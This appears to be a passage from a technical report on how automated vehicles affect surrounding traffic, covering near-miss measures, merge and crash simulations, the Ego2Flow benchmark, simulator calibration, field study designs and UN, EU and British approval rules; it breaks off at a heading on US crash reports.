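Crashes are so rare that a few hours of simulated traffic will usually include none. Analysts count near misses instead, using surrogate safety measures. The most common is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 40 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. Analysts set a threshold, count the moments below it as conflicts, and compare the counts with and without automated vehicles.

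In *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges*, Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020) show how much a detail of driving software can affect nearby road users. They simulated a two-lane motorway with an on-ramp and two types of automated vehicle. The reactive type responds to a merging car only once the middle of that car has crossed the lane line. The predictive type responds as soon as the car starts to move over, and also adjusts its speed beforehand when it predicts that a car will merge. All merging cars had human drivers, who could abandon an attempt if it became unsafe.

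The researchers counted a conflict when two vehicles passed the same point less than half a second apart. They estimated severity from the change in speed a collision would cause, and they combined the likelihood and energy of a crash in a single risk score. They ran 18 combinations of traffic and automated share, ten times each.

The harm from reactive vehicles became prominent once they exceeded 10 per cent of the main-road traffic. Drivers abandoned more merges. At a 50 per cent share with a busy ramp, they abandoned about 30, compared with fewer than one among predictive vehicles. Risk peaked halfway through a merge in front of a reactive vehicle but stayed low throughout in front of a predictive one.

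These results could have arisen because human and automated cars followed different equations. To check, Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues gave every car the same following equation and varied only the response to merging. On a busy ramp, there were an average of 411 conflicts when cars responded reactively and 6 when they responded predictively.

The size of that ratio depends on idealised sensors and a simple model of merging, and the traffic never broke down into a jam. The direction of the effect is more convincing because it stayed the same when the equation changed. The drivers who abandoned their merges were humans on the ramp, and a test that checks only whether the automated vehicle hits the merging car could pass both designs.

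The measures didn't always agree, so the conclusion could depend on which one was reported. In the main simulations, conflicts rose with the share of either kind of automated vehicle, partly because these vehicles accelerated more gently, but the risk score barely changed as the share of predictive ones rose. Lengthening the merging lane from 300 to 500 metres in all-human traffic raised conflicts from 25 to 39 but cut the expected severity by a third.

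### How time to collision can mislead

Time to collision is a poor guide to crash risk when cars follow closely at the same speed. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite however small the gap. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues note that most simulation studies assess safety by the likelihood of rear-end crashes, using measures such as time to collision.

In *Simulation-based impact projection of autonomous vehicle deployment using real traffic flow*, Andreotti, Selpi and Boyraz give their automated vehicles a time gap of 0.5 seconds and a standstill gap of 1.5 metres. At 90 km/h, such a car follows 14 metres behind the one ahead. If the leader brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard half a second later, the follower stops with 1.5 metres to spare. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower still brakes at 6 m/s², they collide at a closing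 speed of about 30 km/h. In both cases, the time to collision is infinite until the leader brakes, because the cars are travelling at the same speed.

The car 40 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s looks worse on this measure, yet it needs to brake at only 1.25 m/s² to avoid a crash. The number of conflicts can therefore fall as more automated vehicles follow closely at matched speeds, even if an emergency stop has become more likely to cause a crash. The safe-distance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would detect this problem. It requires a gap of about 26 metres for a follower that doesn't accelerate while responding and then brakes at 6 m/s² behind a leader that might brake at 8 m/s².

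The simulator's assumptions about other drivers also matter. By default, the simulation by Andreotti and colleagues models each vehicle as expecting the car ahead to brake as hard as it would itself. The human-driven cars brake at about 4 m/s² and the automated ones at 6, so a person behind an automated car would expect gentler braking than the car can produce. This can make an automated car hard to follow even if it follows other cars safely. Andreotti and colleagues call the default a very strong assumption in mixed traffic and test alternatives.

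### A nationwide simulation for Japan

Researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute simulated crashes directly instead of using near-miss measures. Their simulated drivers and pedestrians act independently and make mistakes, such as looking away, that sometimes lead to collisions. Uchida (2019), in *Impact Assessment (Traffic Accident Reduction)*, based estimates on a large city, a small city and a thinly populated town. The team calculated how much each type of crash fell in each place, then applied those reductions to national crash statistics for similar areas.

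| Vehicles on the road | Casualties | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 75% manual, 25% driver assistance | −22% | −20% |
| 50% manual, 40% driver assistance, 10% Level 3 | −39% | −50% |
| 25% manual, 40% driver assistance, 25% Level 3, 10% Level 4 | −67% | −53% |
| 25% driver assistance, 50% Level 3, 25% Level 4 | −77% | −64% |
| 100% Level 4 | −97% | −86% |

The analysis starts from 391,000 casualties and 2,242 deaths in five main types of crash. These totals cover crashes between two human drivers, so in principle they include harm that a fleet's own record misses. In one of the three places, the crash rate rose by 6 per cent when a quarter of the cars had driver assistance, then fell steeply as automation spread. The rise could be a real effect of mixing vehicles or random variation, since Uchida cautions that stable results need longer simulations.

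*A Nationwide Impact Assessment of Automated Driving Systems on Traffic Safety* (Kitajima, Chouchane and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to drivers who trust the automation too much or too little, including how they take back control. Too much and too little trust both reduced the benefit, but casualties and deaths still fell significantly compared with manual driving.

The figures for high levels of automation depend on how well the simulated cars drive. *Visualize the effects of reducing traffic accidents through Automated Driving*, a Japan Automobile Research Institute follow-up covering 2019 and 2020, found only a small benefit for pedestrians crossing the road and for collisions at junctions. The institute attributes this to the low share of vehicles at Level 3 and above, and to simulated sensors that can't detect someone who steps out from behind an obstacle.

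The same follow-up found that simulated traffic volumes at the main points in the large city were within 10 per cent of real ones, and it compared crash locations with police maps. A further check, directly relevant to traffic flow, would test whether the simulated drivers crash more often when speeds swing up and down, and whether the increase is roughly the 8 per cent per mph that Zheng and colleagues found in Portland.

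## Evaluation methods that measure effects on other traffic

The Japanese crash estimates cover collisions between any two vehicles but leave out delay. A method that judges an automated vehicle by its effect on traffic has to include both crashes and delay, and it has to count everyone on the road as well as the people waiting to enter it.

The evaluation also needs to compare traffic without the automated vehicles to traffic with them, which the *European Common Evaluation Methodology Handbook for Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility* (Innamaa, Aittoniemi and colleagues, 2025) calls the baseline and the treatment. Demand has to be identical in both, and measurement has to continue until any queue has cleared. In the earlier example of a robotaxi that blocks one of two busy lanes for 15 minutes, an analyst who stops measuring when it drives away will count only a third of the 112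 vehicle-hours of delay.

Testing a single penetration rate isn't enough, because the effect on traffic can change with the share of automated vehicles. In the Munich simulation, trips took about 10 per cent longer when 20 to 40 per cent of vehicles were automated, but about as long as usual when all of them were. Innamaa and colleagues suggest testing shares of 10, 50 and 100 per cent.

The number of simulations grows quickly. In an example from the handbook, an analyst sorts Europe's motorways into ten types and simulates each at four traffic volumes, with and without automated cars, which makes 80 scenarios. Testing all three shares of automated cars would raise the total to 160. Running each scenario 12 times, as the Munich researchers did, would take 1,920 runs.

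### How Ego2Flow measures traffic

Few evaluations meet most of these requirements. *Ego2Flow*, released by Dong and colleagues in November 2026, comes close. It runs actual driving software in simulated city traffic, whereas most mixed-traffic simulations use an equation in place of that software.

The benchmark has six maps, based on parts of Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. They run in CARLA, an open-source simulator that renders streets in 3D, so the benchmark can test software that drives from camera images. To check the rendering, Dong and colleagues gave a separate driving model real and simulated images of the same moments. The five-second paths it planned from the two sets of images differed by 0.80 metres on average, 9 per cent less than with the next-best map-building method.

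Each city has eight test areas, which makes 48 scenarios. They fall into three tasks:

- **Sustained traffic** (24 scenarios): the vehicles serve a fixed sequence of trip requests.
- **Bottleneck** (12): a lane restriction, or a limit on how fast traffic can leave, holds vehicles back for a set time. Recording continues while the queue recovers.
- **Disturbance** (12): a lead car outside the tested software's control brakes sharply, and the benchmark tracks a fixed set of followers.

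Dong and colleagues run every scenario twice, once with the tested software driving all the vehicles and once with it driving about 30 per cent of them. In the mixed run, BasicAgent, a simple program that comes with CARLA, drives the rest.

They calculate the average delay per trip as

delay = (1/N) × Σ ∫ (1 − α(t)) dt

N is the number of trip requests, and α is the vehicle's speed as a fraction of the free-flow speed on its route, capped at 1. The integral for each trip runs from the request until the vehicle arrives or the observation window ends. A trip that waits 30 seconds to enter the road has α = 0 for that time, which adds 30 seconds of delay. If the vehicle then drives at half the free-flow speed for 60 seconds before arriving, that adds another 30 seconds. For a completed trip, the result matches FHWA's definition of delay. The cap prevents a car from offsetting earlier delay by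 speeding. A vehicle that leaves its legal route accumulates delay until the window ends.

For the disturbance task, they also calculate a peak speed-loss ratio, which is the largest speed loss among the followers divided by the lead car's speed loss. A follower's speed loss is its average speed before the event minus its lowest speed afterwards. If the lead car slows from 12 to 8 m/s and the worst-affected follower slows from 12 to 2 m/s, the ratio is 10/4 = 2.5.

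The other six measures are throughput, collisions, hard braking, time spent at a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, variation in speed, and energy use. The throughput score is the share of requested trips that vehicles complete. For each of the other seven measures, a result x becomes a score

u = 1 / (1 + x/c)

where c is a fixed scale, the value of x that earns a score of one half. The scale is 60 seconds for delay, one collision per vehicle-kilometre for collisions, and 1 for the peak speed-loss ratio. The total is the plain average of the eight scores, multiplied by 100.

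### Results for five driving programs

Dong and colleagues tested two rule-based controllers and three learned models. One rule-based controller uses the Intelligent Driver Model, and the other is Traffic Manager, which CARLA uses to drive background cars. The learned models, LEAD, UniAD and Alpamayo, turn sensor data directly into driving decisions.

| Software | Total score | Delay per trip | Trips completed | Collisions per vehicle-km | Peak speed-loss ratio |
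|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 71.8 | 20 s | 89% | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Traffic Manager | 64.6 | 25 s | 81% | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| LEAD | 54.2 | 46 s | 56% | 0.20 | 5.5 |
| UniAD | 49.2 | 64 s | 33% | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| Alpamayo | 37.5 | 72 s | 34% | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The totals are as published. The figures for delay, collisions and speed loss come from applying the scoring rule in reverse to the published average scores. They are approximate and tend to understate the true averages, because the score falls more slowly as results get worse. For example, a delay score of 0.751 corresponds to 60 × (1/0.751 − 1), or about 20 seconds, and a score of 0.455 corresponds to about 72 seconds.

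The speed-loss column can be compared with a test by Gunter and colleagues, in which a slowdown of 6 mph grew to 25 mph along a line of eight real cars, a ratio of about 4.2. By this measure, the three learned models did about as badly as the 2018 cruise control in that test.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95 out of 100 on the single-vehicle benchmark Bench2Drive, 8 points above the previous best. Dong and colleagues suggest that strong performance by one vehicle does not necessarily lead to better traffic.

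### What the ranking can support

The claim is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it in isolation. The two rule-based controllers read every vehicle's exact position and speed from the simulator, while the learned models must infer them from sensor data. Some of the 17.6-point gap between LEAD and the Intelligent Driver Model therefore reflects differences in perception rather than in behaviour toward other traffic. Nguyen and colleagues observe that learned models in CARLA have levelled off well below the rule-based programs they learn from, and those programs also have access to the simulator's true state.

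A Bench2Drive score of 95 also overstates how reliably software handles single-vehicle driving. The benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 metres each, and its score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. If software loses 5 per cent of its score every 150 metres and the losses compound, it keeps only about half its score over 2 kilometres. An intermediate version of LEAD scored 89 on Bench2Drive and 42 on a benchmark with 2-kilometre routes. LEAD's poor results in sustained traffic may therefore partly reflect ordinary driving errors that short routes rarely expose.

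The collision results support the same conclusion. Traffic Manager had the fewest collisions, roughly one every 11 kilometres, while Michigan's human drivers have about one recorded crash every 540,000 kilometres. Even allowing for light contacts that police would never record, none of these programs drives safely by real-world standards, and crashed or stuck cars can cause delay however considerately other cars are driven. Dong and colleagues would need software that is already safe to show that good vehicle-level performance can coexist with bad traffic. They could also score each program on the usual single-vehicle measures in the same 96 runs and compare the two rankings.

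The way LEAD was trained hints that the effect is real. Nguyen and colleagues trained it to imitate a driving program that they had made more cautious. The program brakes for nearby hazards even when they aren't on a collision course, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars at unprotected turns. Together with limits on what the program could see, these changes raised the single-vehicle score of an earlier model by 11 points on the longer routes. That score penalises some excess caution, such as getting stuck, but doesn't measure how much time other drivers lose. LEAD was also trained in CARLA, so unfamiliar graphics are a less likely explanation for its traffic score.

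The evaluation has no human baseline, because BasicAgent follows rules and nobody has fitted it to human driving. A score of 71.8 therefore doesn't show whether a city would be better or worse off than it is today. The published table also averages the runs at 30 per cent and 100 per cent penetration, which hides any effect of the penetration rate.

Some of the measures can mislead on their own. UniAD has the best score for steady speed but completed only a third of its trips, and cars that barely move also have very steady speeds. The speed-loss ratio is based on the follower that loses the most speed, so a follower that slows for an unrelated reason counts as if the lead car had slowed it.

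Two more experiments would settle much of this. The first would separate the effects of perception from those of driving decisions, either by giving a learned model's planner the simulator's true state or by feeding the Intelligent Driver Model noisy sensor data. The second would add a driver model fitted to recordings of human drivers in the same six cities.

### Making the simulator match real traffic

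Fitting simulated drivers to real ones is difficult because an analyst can match the traffic as a whole and still get individual drivers wrong. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method intended to match both.

Their field data came from one automated vehicle that recorded itself and surrounding cars for half an hour in June 2023 on a 10-kilometre expressway route in Changchun, China. In the first stage, they adjusted how many vehicles entered the simulated road at each entrance until the density and the test car's average speed were close to the recorded values. Twelve entrances with four possible flows each give nearly 17 million combinations. They tested 64, chosen so that the effect of each entrance could be measured separately.

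The second stage adjusts how drivers behave. Another 64 runs identify which ten of the 20 driving parameters matter most. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best settings found so far, then tunes those ten to match car-following gaps, the gaps drivers accept when changing lanes, and the number of cars that cut in front of the test vehicle.

This method cut the total error in vehicle behaviour by 83.5 per cent compared with one that matches only the traffic, according to the results section. The figure in the paper's conclusion is 96.9 per cent for what seems to be the same comparison. Averaged over both levels, accuracy improved by 51.9 per cent, and calibration took 76.8 per cent less time. The remaining errors ranged from 9.0 to 27.4 per cent.

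Nearly all of the average gain came from lane changes and cut-ins, and the improvement in following gaps wasn't statistically significant. More realistic lane changes would help in studying merges, where Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues found large differences between automated designs, but they do little for estimating capacity, which depends on the gaps. The method also became slightly worse at reproducing traffic volume and speed. Hu and colleagues accept this because they want realistic encounters for testing a vehicle, but measuring delay requires accurate volume and speed.

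All the real measurements come from that one half-hour, so the study shows that the simulation fits one afternoon well, but not that it can predict another. The cut-in measure is also crude, because a simulation that is off by one car has an error of 100 per cent.

The method needs little field data but a lot of computing time. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which one automated vehicle's software takes between 0.035 and 0.9 seconds to compute each 0.1-second step. Even at the fastest speed, a simulated hour takes 21 minutes with one such vehicle and would take 35 hours with a hundred of them on a single processor. This is a strong practical reason to test the real software on small areas, as in *Ego2Flow*, and to use simpler equations for whole cities.

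### From one driver to a whole country

Multi-level frameworks combine detailed small-scale models with simpler large-scale ones. *A Multi-Level Framework for Traffic Safety Assessment under Automated Driving Functionalities*, by Charoniti, Klunder and Meeuwissen (2024), gives practitioners step-by-step guidance on choosing models and tools, from the individual driver up to society. Their earlier conference paper, *Determining Traffic Safety Impact of AD using a Multi-Level Approach* (2022), identifies the driver, the vehicle, the surrounding traffic and the large scale as the levels to model.

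Each level supplies what the next one lacks. For example, if track data show that drivers brake 0.3 seconds late behind a certain automated car, a traffic simulation can estimate how many extra conflicts per kilometre the delay causes at a given flow and share of automated vehicles. Data on traffic volume by road type can then scale that result to a national estimate. This framework takes little extra work if the models already exist, and it shows which step is least reliable. However, errors carry over from one level to the next, so a bad guess about the delay would affect the national estimate, and readers could not tell that the estimate relied on a guess.

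The EU's LEVITATE project developed forecasting methods for city governments. *Methods for forecasting the impacts of connected and automated vehicles* (Elvik, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) summarises each effect as a dose-response curve. The dose is the share of vehicles that are automated, and the response is the percentage change in an outcome such as travel time. There are separate curves for motorways, signalised junctions, priority junctions and roundabouts. A planner can read off the estimated effect of a 30 per cent share, for example, without running a simulation.

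The accuracy of the curves depends on the studies behind them. Elvik and colleagues reported a consensus that connected and automated vehicles would raise capacity and reduce crashes, but the size of the effects varied considerably. Later work has weakened the consensus on capacity, since Lyu and colleagues found lower flow at city speeds when they used the recorded behaviour of real automated vehicles. A curve based only on the share of automated vehicles also treats them all as alike, and it can't represent a whole fleet stopping at once. The project did consider knock-on effects such as extra travel, and it calculated best and worst cases.

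Other European frameworks also treat the vehicle and the traffic separately. EUCAR (2022), the car industry's research body, gives each its own chapter in a code of practice for automated driving. *Developing EU-CEM* (2026), which covers the development of the EU handbook, reports that a working group from the EU, the US and Japan classed safety as a direct effect and network efficiency as an indirect one. It also notes that indirect effects on society are difficult to establish. In a doctoral thesis, Oikonomou aims to test the weakest step in the evaluation by comparing crash risk in simulations with crashes in the field.

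### Track tests of growing disturbances

On a test track, researchers can directly measure how automated driving affects following vehicles. They use either a line of identical automated cars behind a lead car or a group of ordinary drivers behind one automated car. In both setups, they repeat the runs with people driving the tested cars.

A few test runs are enough to detect strong amplification. At 23 per cent per car, as in the eight-car line, a slowdown more than quadruples over seven followers. Weak amplification takes many more runs to detect. If each follower adds 2 per cent, a slowdown grows by about 15 per cent over seven cars. If the result also varies by 20 per cent from run to run, researchers would need about 28 runs with each type of line to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from a human-driven line. That would take eight cars, eight drivers and a few days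 of track time, which a car maker could easily afford but a university could afford only with difficulty.

A vehicle-in-the-loop test costs less because it doesn't require hiring a line of drivers. One real car drives on the track while a computer simulates the traffic around it, so the test includes the car's real braking and sensing delays. Ard, Guo and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic*. Because the drivers behind the car are simulated, the test can show how the car behaves but not how real drivers behind it would.

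### Comparisons on real streets

Benchmarks such as *Ego2Flow* fix the number of trips. This works for comparing driving software but leaves out any traffic that a robotaxi service adds. Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) reports complaints that empty robotaxis add to traffic in already congested areas. Only measurements on real streets can show a robotaxi service's total effect on traffic.

A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of automated vehicles from other changes in traffic. Cooper (2025) told the county transportation authority's board in *Approve the 2025 San Francisco Congestion Management Program* that speeds on San Francisco's main roads and freeways fell by 4 to 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Robotaxis were operating in the city, but the slowdown could also reflect other changes that year, when traffic was still settling after the pandemic.

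The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which takes the change on streets that gained robotaxis and subtracts the change on similar streets that didn't. If speeds fell by 5 per cent on the first group and 3 per cent on the second, the estimated effect is a fall of 2 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without robotaxis. An analyst can partly check this by seeing whether speeds on the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years.

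Two studies of road charges show what the method can and can't detect. *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion* (2022) found that a Chicago tax notably reduced ride-hailing trips linked to the city centre, but speeds there rose by only 0.8 per cent, which wasn't statistically significant. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues found in *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* that speeds inside the charging zone rose by about 10 per cent.

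Suppose the gap between the two groups of streets varies by 2 per cent from month to month for unrelated reasons. An analyst would detect a 10 per cent effect almost at once, but would need about 98 months of data before the change and another 98 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.8 per cent effect. If a notable cut in ride-hailing barely changed Chicago's speeds, a robotaxi fleet's effect on average city speed may well be too small to detect this way, though it could still be large on a particular street at a particular hour.

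Cook and colleagues found that roads throughout the New York metropolitan area got faster, not just those in the zone. Robotaxis could also affect streets they rarely use, because queues spill over and drivers change routes. If the comparison streets are affected too, subtracting their change removes part of the real effect. An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing comparison streets farther away, but they will be a poorer match.

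A switchback experiment gives stronger evidence. The operator changes something, such as the following gap or the number of empty cars on the road, on randomly chosen days, and the analyst compares speeds on those days with speeds on the others. Randomization evens out differences in demand and weather over time. The equipment costs almost nothing, but the operator must consent. Waymo's suspension of freeway driving in November 2026 is an unplanned version with a single switch, but Waymo's share of freeway traffic is probably too small to detectably affect average speeds.

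The analyst can also measure a robotaxi's effect on the cars behind it instead of on the whole city. Using cameras that follow every vehicle on a stretch of road, the analyst could pair each robotaxi with a human-driven car that passed the same place in similar traffic, then compare how hard the next five drivers braked and how much time each lost. Hayat and colleagues have done the tracking part on Interstate 24, where they identified one controlled car's path in the recorded traffic. *I-24 MOTION* (2023), which describes the cameras there, lists other sites that record vehicle paths, including ones in Munich, Braunschweig and Osaka.

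This design would measure effects that crash records miss, as far back as the fourth car in the line. The equipment is expensive. The instrumented stretch of Interstate 24 has about 66 cameras a mile, but a study of a few busy junctions would need far fewer.

Robotaxis could supply some of the data, since their sensors also detect the vehicles around them. *RoboSense* (2026) proposes using fleets to monitor city traffic, and finds that with the right balance of goals, routing the cars to collect data can even raise their average speed. An operator's logs would show how the drivers behind its cars brake. But the fleet records only the streets it uses, so it can't supply data for the comparison streets, and a regulator would rely on the company under study for the evidence.

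### One score for safety and flow

Dong and colleagues combine their eight measures because a program may improve one aspect of traffic and worsen another. The Intelligent Driver Model beats LEAD on all eight measures, so it ranks higher under any weighting. Its lead over Traffic Manager depends on the weights, because Traffic Manager has fewer collisions and uses less energy. With the other seven measures weighted equally, Traffic Manager would overtake it only if collisions carried about two-thirds of the total weight.

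The scales affect the total score as much as the weights do, and the collision scale is a serious problem. With c at one collision per kilometre, a fleet as safe as human drivers scores almost exactly 1, while software like the Autoware system in the Michigan tests, with about 1,000 times the human crash rate, would score 0.998. In the total score, cutting the average delay from 20 seconds to 19.8 would offset that thousandfold increase in crashes. The scale suits research software that crashes every few kilometres, but it is too coarse to distinguish a good robotaxi from a dangerous one.

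The usual alternative is to convert effects into money, as the LEVITATE project does for cost-benefit analysis, so the analyst must at least state how much delay equals one injury. If an hour of delay is valued at $20 and an injury crash at $200,000, one crash equals 10,000 vehicle-hours of delay, or about 90 of the 15-minute blockages in the earlier example. At those values, the about 841 injury crashes that Waymo has avoided would outweigh the delay it causes unless each robotaxi mile delayed other people by a combined total of nearly two minutes. That margin is wide, but ten following drivers who each lost 11 seconds per mile would use it up. Halving the value of a crash would also halve the margin.

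A sum like this counts every minute equally, but forty minutes lost by one ambulance is worse than one second lost by each of 2,400 commuters. It also allows a company to offset extra crashes with smoother traffic, which few regulators would accept.

A single score is defensible for ranking research software if it is published with the separate results and an analysis of how the ranking changes with the weights. For vehicles on public roads, a minimum safety requirement makes more sense. An analyst would first check that the fleet's crash rate, including crashes among vehicles following the automated ones, is no higher than that of human drivers, and only then compare delay in vehicle-hours, counting blocked emergency vehicles separately.

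## Approval rules and mandatory reporting

Current law covers the first half of that test, a minimum standard of safety, far better than the second. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority checks a new vehicle model against technical rules before it goes on sale, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and regulators rely more on reports of what happens on the road.

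| Rule | What it requires about traffic | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving (draft) | No unreasonable disruption | No set quantity |
| UN Regulation No. 157 on lane keeping | Stable driving and a minimum gap | The gap |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Adapting to traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow | Time and place of each safety stop, in the vehicle's own log |
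| Britain's draft safety principles | Nothing specific | Road safety across the country, in a yearly report |
| US crash-reporting order | Nothing | Crashes, including some without contact |
| California's 2026 rules | Leaving an emergency area on request | Immobilised vehicles, hard braking, miles driven |

### The UN's two texts

In June 2026, UN News reported a UN forum's decision on automated driving. The forum adopted two texts because its members belong to two different treaties. The United States belongs to the treaty for global technical regulations, which each country decides how to write into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comment, a country that is unable to adopt such a regulation must notify the forum and give the reason.

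The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that use type approval, and it isn't law yet. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it takes effect after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

Both texts depend heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations on a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports a co-chair of the working group as saying that they rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley similarly points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. It does require that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a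 collision". Read broadly, this could include the crash between the third and fourth cars in the line, since a car can cause a collision without being in it.

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft UN Regulation concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic. Almost every car makes others adjust their speed, so the paragraph's effect depends on what counts as "unreasonable". Britain has proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under it, an automated vehicle could join from an on-ramp, slow for traffic lights or wait at an unprotected turn without breaching the requirement, even though other drivers have to adapt.

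Few people would object to a robotaxi that waits at a turn, but they do object when it lets ten usable gaps go by or stops in a live lane for four minutes until a remote operator answers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance could be adopted in March 2027, possibly two months after the regulation takes effect. The working group also foresees at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so a numerical limit could still be added to the rules.

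### Following gaps in Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers a narrower kind of system, which drives a car in its lane on motorway-type roads and hands control back to the driver when necessary. The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), applies up to 60 km/h. It sets a minimum time gap that grows with speed, and the time gap affects capacity more than any other driving behaviour. The last column below shows the capacity formula's result for a lane of 5-metre cars that all keep exactly this minimum gap.

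| Speed | Minimum gap | Same gap in metres | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 | about 1,240 |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 | about 1,710 |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 | about 1,890 |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 | about 1,950 |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 | about 1,940 |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 | about 1,890 |

Flow peaks at roughly 42 km/h and then falls, because the gap in metres grows faster than the speed. Even the peak is about 8 per cent below the Dutch motorway capacity of 2,130.

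The minimum gap hardly matters in slow traffic. With the settings that Lyu and colleagues fitted to human drivers following other human drivers, a driver leaves about 6 metres at 10 km/h, twice what the rule requires. The two gaps are equal just above 50 km/h, and at higher speeds the rule requires slightly more than the average driver leaves. However, the rule sets no maximum gap. A system that always kept a 4-second gap would meet the table's minimums, but a lane of such cars at 60 km/h would carry only about 840 vehicles an hour.

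A time gap that grows with speed also helps stability. In the stability condition for cruise control, T is the number of metres by which the target gap grows for each extra metre per second of speed. With a constant time gap, T equals the time gap. Under the UN table, T is 2.2 at 60 km/h, although the time gap is 1.6 seconds. With gains of 0.2 and no sensing delay, a line of cars is stable if T is at least 2.32, so cars keeping the minimum gap at 60 km/h would be nearly stable. At 30 km/h, T is only 1.6, and the same cars would clearly amplify slow disturbances.

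The amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), extends the rule to 130 km/h and defines string instability by how one car responds to the car in front. An engineer could test for string instability with two cars and a speed recorder in each. The regulation also requires "stable, low-dynamic, longitudinal behaviour", but sets no numerical threshold for this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group working on higher speeds wanted smooth driving that does not cause string instability.

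For those higher speeds, the group worked on following distances in line with traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Korea's expert had already said that traffic rules governed the regulation's time gaps. The law on safe following therefore largely determines lane capacity. If a country required a two-second gap at 100 km/h, a lane of these cars could carry at most about 1,650 vehicles an hour.

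Two other clauses may do more for the drivers behind. When another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the system must restore the minimum gap "without any harsh braking", except in an emergency. Such cut-ins set off traffic breakdowns in Kerner's ACC simulations. The regulation also requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one", so the duty extends to the other cars in the line.

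### The European Union

For vehicles that need no driver, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) comes closer to imposing a duty about traffic flow. The 2022 text requires the system to adapt to surrounding traffic in a suitably safety-oriented way, for example by "avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic". Flow is only an example, and it ranks below safety. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

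The 2022 text is more specific about stops. A vehicle that can't continue must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and halt in the safest possible place given the surrounding traffic. The braking limit helps the drivers behind, but it can't protect them all. A vehicle braking at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 24 metres. If each driver behind it follows one second behind the car ahead and needs 1.5 seconds to react, each has about 7 metres less to brake in than the driver ahead. The first follower must then brake at 5.6 m/s², and the second would need 9.4 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. If the automated vehicle braked at 3 m/s² instead, the second follower would need only 5.3 m/s².

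After such a stop, a remote operator can ask the car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, or 100 metres a minute. The vehicle must log every safety stop, request to the remote operator and reply, along with its position and the time to within a second. With this log and a traffic count for the street, an analyst has most of the data needed to estimate the delay each stop causes to traffic behind the car. EU and national law determine whether a city can access the log for this purpose.

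Both this regulation and Regulation 157 require systems to be free of unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) suggests that an assessor could compare a system with a careful human driver on any chosen metric, including changes in traffic flow. The EU text defines unreasonable risk as extra risk to occupants and other road users, so this reading fits crashes farther back in the line of traffic well but is a stretch for ordinary delay.

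### Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" by itself before the government authorises it. The transport secretary must judge this with particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which the government published in draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft's ten principles include smooth control, predictable behaviour and safe interaction with emergency services. None mentions flow, delay or congestion, but a vehicle that blocked a street could still fall short of the first principle, which is to obey traffic law and the Highway Code.

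The government considered putting a numerical safety target in the statement, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against this because British deployments are too small to give statistically significant results, and collision figures would arrive too late to help with an authorisation. The sample-size objection is weaker for delay, because minutes of blocked lane build up much faster than crashes do.

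The Act contains one traffic-level test. The principles must aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without automated vehicles, and the transport secretary must report every year on whether this is happening. Taken literally, that comparison includes crashes between two human drivers. But the draft assumes that if each automated vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. The ACC experiments, in which ordinary cars formed an unstable line, give reason to doubt such inferences from single vehicles to traffic.

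The consultation was due to run until 9 September 2026, and the government intends to put the final statement to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

### US crash reports and California's new rules

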